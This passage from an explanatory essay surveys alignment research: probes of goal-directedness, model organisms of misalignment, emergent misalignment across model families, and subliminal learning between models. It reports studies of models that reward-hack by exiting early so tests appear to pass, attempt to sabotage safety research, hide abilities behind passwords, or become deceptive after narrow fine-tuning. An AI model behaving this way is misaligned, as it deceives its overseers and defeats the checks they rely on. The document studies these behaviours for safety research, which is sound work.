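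*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigating grids. The model's performance depended on how hard the grid was, and changes that should not have mattered had little effect. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it from its goal. The researchers also trained *probes*, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, and could recover roughly where the agent and its goal were. The activity contained information about longer plans before the model reasoned about a move, and mostly about the next step afterwards.

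Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights, the numbers set during training, which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They think it failed because networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways. This result counts less against the study of GPT-OSS-20B, because that study examined the model's activity during a task rather than its raw weights. A better objection to that study is that a system trying to avoid the goal could also use a map with the goal marked on it. That study's probes found evidence that the model represented the goal's location, but only the model's behaviour showed that it was heading there.

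All these experiments gave the model a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both released in 2025), choose their own goals and compared them with people. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar. Knowing how well a model pursues the goals users give it may therefore not be enough to predict which goals it would choose.

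### Frames of reference and profiles

The thermostat is an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition if its designers count as part of the system, and not if they don't. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether anything is an agent depends on where an observer draws its boundary, which events count as its own actions, what counts as a goal and what counts as adapting. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, since a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the track. People who agree on the frame can still measure the same speed. Two laboratories could likewise agree on whether a coding assistant is an agent if both specified which system they meant, the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and instructions.

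Other researchers have replaced the yes-or-no question with a profile. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) rates systems on how far they act without supervision, how much they can affect their surroundings, how complex their goals are and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A Go program would get a low rating for range, however well it plays. A coding assistant would get a higher one, but its rating for effect on its surroundings would depend on whether its user let it change files or only read them.

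Profiles help with the intermediate cases that Kuhn's account could not handle. If developers gradually add memory and tools to a chatbot, nobody has to decide when it becomes an agent. Researchers can treat systems that rate high on all four scales as their clear cases and record how far other systems fall short. But they cannot rate the complexity of a system's goals without some idea of what those goals are.

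### Whether agreement about "agent" extends to "goal"

Researchers could probably agree that a current coding assistant, working on a task it does well, is an agent. It passes more of the tests than the other candidates, and people with different theories can accept it as an agent for different reasons. They do not, however, agree about its goal.

Almost everyone would call a mouse in a maze an agent, but Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals might lead it to the same place. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because an observer can always describe a goal more or less specifically. This seems too strong. To help tell the three goals apart, an experimenter could swap the cheese for a different piece, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see what it does.

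Such experiments also work on simpler systems. A thermostat with an ice pack on its sensor will heat a room that is already hot, because it controls the sensor's temperature directly and the room's only indirectly. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* mutants that could not use the sugar galactose still swam towards it, following a chemical signal that usually leads to food. The CoinRun networks ran to the place where the coin usually was. In each case, two possible goals coincided under normal conditions, and an experimenter learned more by separating them.

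Sturtevant separated genes in a similar way, by finding flies with only one of two traits that usually appeared together. But geneticists were looking for places on a chromosome, which holds a limited number of genes, whereas any number of goals could fit what an AI system has done so far. For example, someone can hide some tests from a coding assistant to find out whether its goal is to write a working program or only to pass the tests it can see. If it also passes the hidden tests, its goal may be a working program or its user's approval, and telling those apart would take another experiment.

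## Whether findings in one AI model hold for others

An experiment with hidden tests might reveal what one coding assistant is aiming at. But its maker will probably replace it soon, and other companies sell assistants built on other models. Alignment researchers therefore need to know when a result about one model is evidence about another. Much of what they know about this comes from models they trained to misbehave.

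### Models trained to misbehave

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed building "model organisms of misalignment". They worried most about AI systems that deceive the people training them, and there was almost no evidence about whether such systems would arise. To deceive its developers, a system needs several abilities at once, such as recognising when it is in training and planning around that. Hubinger and colleagues suggested first producing each ability in a separate model and combining the abilities later.

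Alignment researchers took the idea of a controlled stand-in from biology. They could give a model the condition they feared, vary its training to see what made the condition worse, and try out treatments. But biologists generalise from one organism to others mainly because of common descent, and borrowing the term "model organism" did not give alignment researchers that reason.

The proposal allowed for different degrees of realism. At one extreme, researchers instruct a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. At the other, a model misbehaves even though its developers tried to prevent it, which is evidence that the same thing could happen by accident. Between these extremes, how hard researchers must push a model to make it misbehave gives a rough idea of how far off the problem is. A sceptic can reply that a model that needed a lot of pushing is poor evidence of how models behave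 without it.

Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism* (2026), sorts these models by what researchers want from them:

- *Worst-case* organisms are meant to be harder to deal with than any real system. For example, a password-locked model hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If a technique for uncovering hidden abilities works on this model, it should also work on an ordinary one.
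- *Natural* organisms come from a realistic training process that researchers have changed in a plausible way, to see what happens.
- *Constructed* organisms come from training directly for the trait of interest, by a method that no developer would use for a product.

One reader of Ward's post wanted to add *knockouts*. Biologists make a knockout by disabling a gene in an animal to learn what the gene normally does. A chatbot trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse harmful requests is similar. Ward would count it as a natural organism, because it helps people understand a training process. The same reader had planned to call constructed organisms "trait models".

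"Trait model" is a good name because such a model may share the symptoms of the real thing without sharing the cause, like a mouse bred to have a disease. The closest thing to Morgan's flies is a normally trained model that many laboratories study, such as one of Google's Gemma models. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, so different laboratories can work on exactly the same model, and researchers have built tools for examining it.

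### Traces left by the training

Researchers usually make a constructed organism by *fine-tuning*, training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They often use the organism to test an *interpretability method*, a technique that examines a model's internal activity to find out what the model has learned. If the method finds the trait they planted, they have some reason to trust it on ordinary models.

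Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this test may be too easy. They examined 33 organisms made from seven ordinary models. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats.

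Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through each organism and through the model it came from. They averaged the internal activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and subtracted one average from the other. They translated the difference into words, and also amplified it while the organism was writing. When they amplified it in an organism trained to give risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the organism wrote about high-growth stocks.

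An AI agent with these results and five prompts to try on the models identified the broad aim of the training for 30 of the 33 organisms. Without the results, an agent succeeded for only 39%, even with fifty prompts. The ordinary training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues think the organisms had overfitted. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its score by favouring cakes whatever the topic. Adding an equal amount of unrelated training text stopped the agent from finding the aim, but in some models it also weakened the false beliefs.

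In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that behave alike are equally easy to interpret. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They installed each quirk in seven ways. Six of these added a stage of training to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that convey the quirk indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated text. The seventh put the quirk into the answer pairs that the model's own developers had used, so it needed no extra stage.

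The researchers adjusted the training until the versions showed their quirk about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points. Then they applied four interpretability methods. Each method worked far better on some versions than on others, and which versions were easiest to interpret depended on the quirk, the method and the original model. The version with the quirk built into normal training was usually among the hardest to interpret. Changing the source of the training examples also affected the results, but shuffling their order had little effect. Adding unrelated text was an unreliable remedy. With one method, it made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about the same in four.

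Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained a model from a different family on a model organism's answers until it had the quirk too. The same method then identified the quirk 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for models that had learned it directly.

Two AI models can share a quirk but produce it in different ways, just as two chickens can be white because of different genes. A breeder can't tell from the feathers which gene is responsible. The models in this experiment were very small and their quirks trivial, so the differences might be larger or smaller for a behavior like deception.

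### Damage to other abilities

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the trait. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined several published sets of organisms, including some trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 responses from these models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. When asked what had inspired a book's author, one model answered that it was PRISM-4's communication style. Most of the organisms also expressed less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and they tended to follow instructions less well.

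One of the PRISM-4 set's creators replied that they had deliberately trained the models without step-by-step reasoning, which probably explained why some could no longer reason properly, and that their main results used other models. Another critic pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to follow precise instructions less well. Both points fairly address particular scores, but neither explains why a model would bring up PRISM-4 in a question about a book.

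Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured such damage and tried to reduce it. They had another AI compare the original model's reasoning about simple maths problems with that of 80 published organisms, which had learned hidden rules for deciding whether to buy a car. On a scale where 100% means the two are indistinguishable, the organisms scored 46.7%. The quality of their conversation was 85.7% of the original's. Much of the damage disappeared when Wang and colleagues retrained the organisms on pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate.

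They then built medical organisms with planted biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Their most successful remedy was to average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

*W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁*

Here *W₀* is the original weights, *W₁* is the weights after fine-tuning, and *q* is the share taken from the fine-tuned model. In one organism with an age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 did not weaken the bias, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak to be useful. As *q* fell, the model's accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

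Wang and colleagues advise against adding general chat data unless there is some other need for it. In all six of their comparisons, it made the model's written reasoning less like the original's. With one set of chat data that contained many lists, 11.1% of the model's reasoning was bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the original's. Adding chat data, which Minder and colleagues recommend as a remedy for one artefact, can therefore produce another.

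Damage does not make planted traits consistently easier or harder to find. When Wang and colleagues re-examined some of Szablewski's models, a simple interpretability method worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. Among the medical organisms, those with more remaining medical knowledge revealed more of a racial bias, while those with more remaining conversational ability revealed less of a gender bias. Adjusting every result by the same amount therefore cannot correct for the damage.

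### Misbehaviour that nobody rewarded

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied misbehaviour that arose in more realistic training. They began with *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. For example, a program can exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating.

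The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began doing things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage AI safety research. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

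A constructed organism trained on examples of sabotage might commit sabotage only because it is imitating them. MacDiarmid's model had no such examples in its coding tasks, so its sabotage is better evidence of what could go wrong by accident. But the researchers supplied the tricks for cheating and selected the tasks, so the experiment was not entirely natural. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely, but models that learn to cheat without such help might generalise differently.

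Ward suggests building the same kind of system in several independent ways and looking for behaviour that all the versions share. Hodgkin and Huxley similarly relied on evidence from many species when they generalised from squid. Researchers have come closest to following Ward's suggestion with a form of misbehaviour that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025.

### Emergent misalignment in different models

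Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write code with security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called *emergent misalignment*. About 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

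Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take part in dangerous sports. They found emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, including in a model with only half a billion parameters (adjustable weights). It appeared both when they adjusted all of a model's parameters and when they trained only a small add-on.

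The original method, training on insecure code, has not transferred as well. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and got the same effect. They then trained twelve open models twice each. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all twelve became misaligned. Someone who had tried only insecure code on small models might have concluded that emergent misalignment occurred only in GPT-4o.

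The medical result is less impressive than it looks because many of the test questions were about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training. Models trained on insecure code usually learned to write it before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, Schreiber and Goldstein could prevent the misalignment by stopping training early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task, but they could not do this with models trained on medical advice.

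Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with the overlap by leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. If a behaviour occurred at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, its score was

*(r′ − r) / (1 − r)*

A rise from 50% to 70% therefore scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model behaves as badly as it can.

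| Model | Average over all behaviours | Deception alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The results are compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation came mostly from the very largest models, and Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters.

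The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least on average. For Gemma 4 the average is misleading, because the model became much more deceptive even though its other behaviour hardly changed. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers untouched. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may be why it hardly changed. A different fine-tuning method might produce a different result.

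Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the scores for at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Two models that both show emergent misalignment may therefore not have the same underlying problem.

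A few per cent of misaligned answers is weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious from its training, because training on harmless material can produce similar rates. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.88% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after fine-tuning on toilet humour. An earlier experiment with deliberately flawed code had given 4.01%.

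### What could replace shared ancestry

Emergent misalignment occurs in models that different companies trained separately, so it does not require the models to be closely related. *Subliminal learning*, however, seemed to occur only between closely related models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. The preference generally did not pass to the student when the teacher and student came from different original models.

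Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a teacher model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and its answer to a number prompt is 2*a* + *b*. If training it to prefer owls raises *a* by 0.1, its answer rises by 0.2. A student model with the teacher's original weights is then trained to match the new answer. The standard training method changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so it raises *a* twice as much as *b*. The student's *a* rises, as the teacher's did, and a higher *a* is associated with preferring owls.

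The same thing happens with billions of weights. Let *d* be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the answers. The teacher's answers change by *Jd*, and the student's first step is proportional to *JᵀJd*. The overlap between the two changes is

*d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²*

This can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument applies only to small steps and requires both models to start with the same weights. If they don't, the student has a different *J*, and its answers differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls.

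*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) went further and argued that the teacher and student models must share a starting point. On this account, the teacher encodes its preference as a pattern of numbers in an essentially random way, and only a model with the same internal structures can decode it.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, by varying one part of the relationship at a time. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

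| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
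| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every kind of teacher-student pair, the teacher passed on preferences more often than chance would explain, so a shared start is not necessary. But the effect was far stronger when teacher and student were copies of one finished model. Sharing only the starting weights gave a much weaker effect in Pythia, and in OLMo it was no better than sharing nothing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer between models with different origins.

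Tang and colleagues got a different result when the student received the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the numbers the teacher wrote. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In a separate comparison of small models, pairs that were copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. How closely the two models are related seems to matter most when the student has little information about the teacher.

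Findings can also depend on how a model is trained and tested. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model, called students, on the same numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured cats. When they adjusted all the weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a very small add-on, it did so 87% of the time. They also found that many students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories. A researcher who tried only one training method and one question could easily have missed the effect.

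Models can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to count letters in words and then answered ordinary instructions. A student model made from the same original model was then trained on those answers, and its accuracy at counting letters rose by about 17 percentage points.

These experiments also bear on extrapolation between models. If a copy can pick up a preference from numbers, the teacher and the copy must connect numbers with preferences in similar ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) has more direct evidence from two models in the OLMo 3 family, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. For each of ten traits, the researchers found an associated direction in the models' internal activity. A direction from one model also helped to predict text that the other wrote under the influence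 of that trait, but this did not work between model families.

Relatedness between AI models can therefore give researchers some of the reason to generalize that shared ancestry gives biologists. Rosa and Seibel estimated the colossal squid's energy use from smaller squid in its family, and a researcher could similarly expect two versions of one original model to work alike internally. Researchers have much less reason to expect this of models that rival companies trained separately, even on similar text.

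Unrelated models can behave alike, just as dolphins and sharks both have a dorsal fin, although dolphins descend from land mammals that had none. The fin works in much the same way in both animals, but similar behaviour in AI models may have different mechanisms. To study subliminal learning, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number occurred. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. An explanation based on Pythia alone would have given too much weight to number frequency.

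### Rerunning training while the models change

Biologists can evolve yeast or bacteria in a laboratory, but they can't rerun the evolutionary split between mice and people with one thing changed. AI researchers can do something close to this. Tang and colleagues compared models that differed only in the order of their training text, and others that differed only in their starting weights. They trained two models themselves for the second comparison, after discovering that the published models they had planned to use did not have different starting weights. They also tested copies saved at intervals during training. Some of these copies were better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one, which researchers could not have learned from the finished models alone.

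Experiments like these are affordable mainly for small models. Most of Tang's detailed results come from a model with 160 million parameters, while the largest model Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned had 671 billion. Outsiders cannot rerun the training of a commercial model because they lack the data and computing power.

The models also change much faster than any species. Fly geneticists in the 1960s could rely on results from the 1910s because they were still working on the same species. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, and the newest models in Domingues's experiment were the least susceptible. Laboratories could keep using an old open model as a standard strain, as Tang and colleagues did with Pythia, but it would resemble current products less with each release.

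Unlike mice, AI models can also change because a result about them was published. Developers may train a new model to resist a well-known problem, and its training data may include descriptions of the problem or even the test questions. Domingues and colleagues could not rule this out for the models they tested.

Researchers can test each new model directly instead of relying on old results, but this takes a lot of fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues had to fine-tune 104 models, not counting the controls, and had the resources for only one run of each combination of model and dataset. A second run might have changed some of the scores considerably. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's twelve models became misaligned in one run on insecure code but not in the other.
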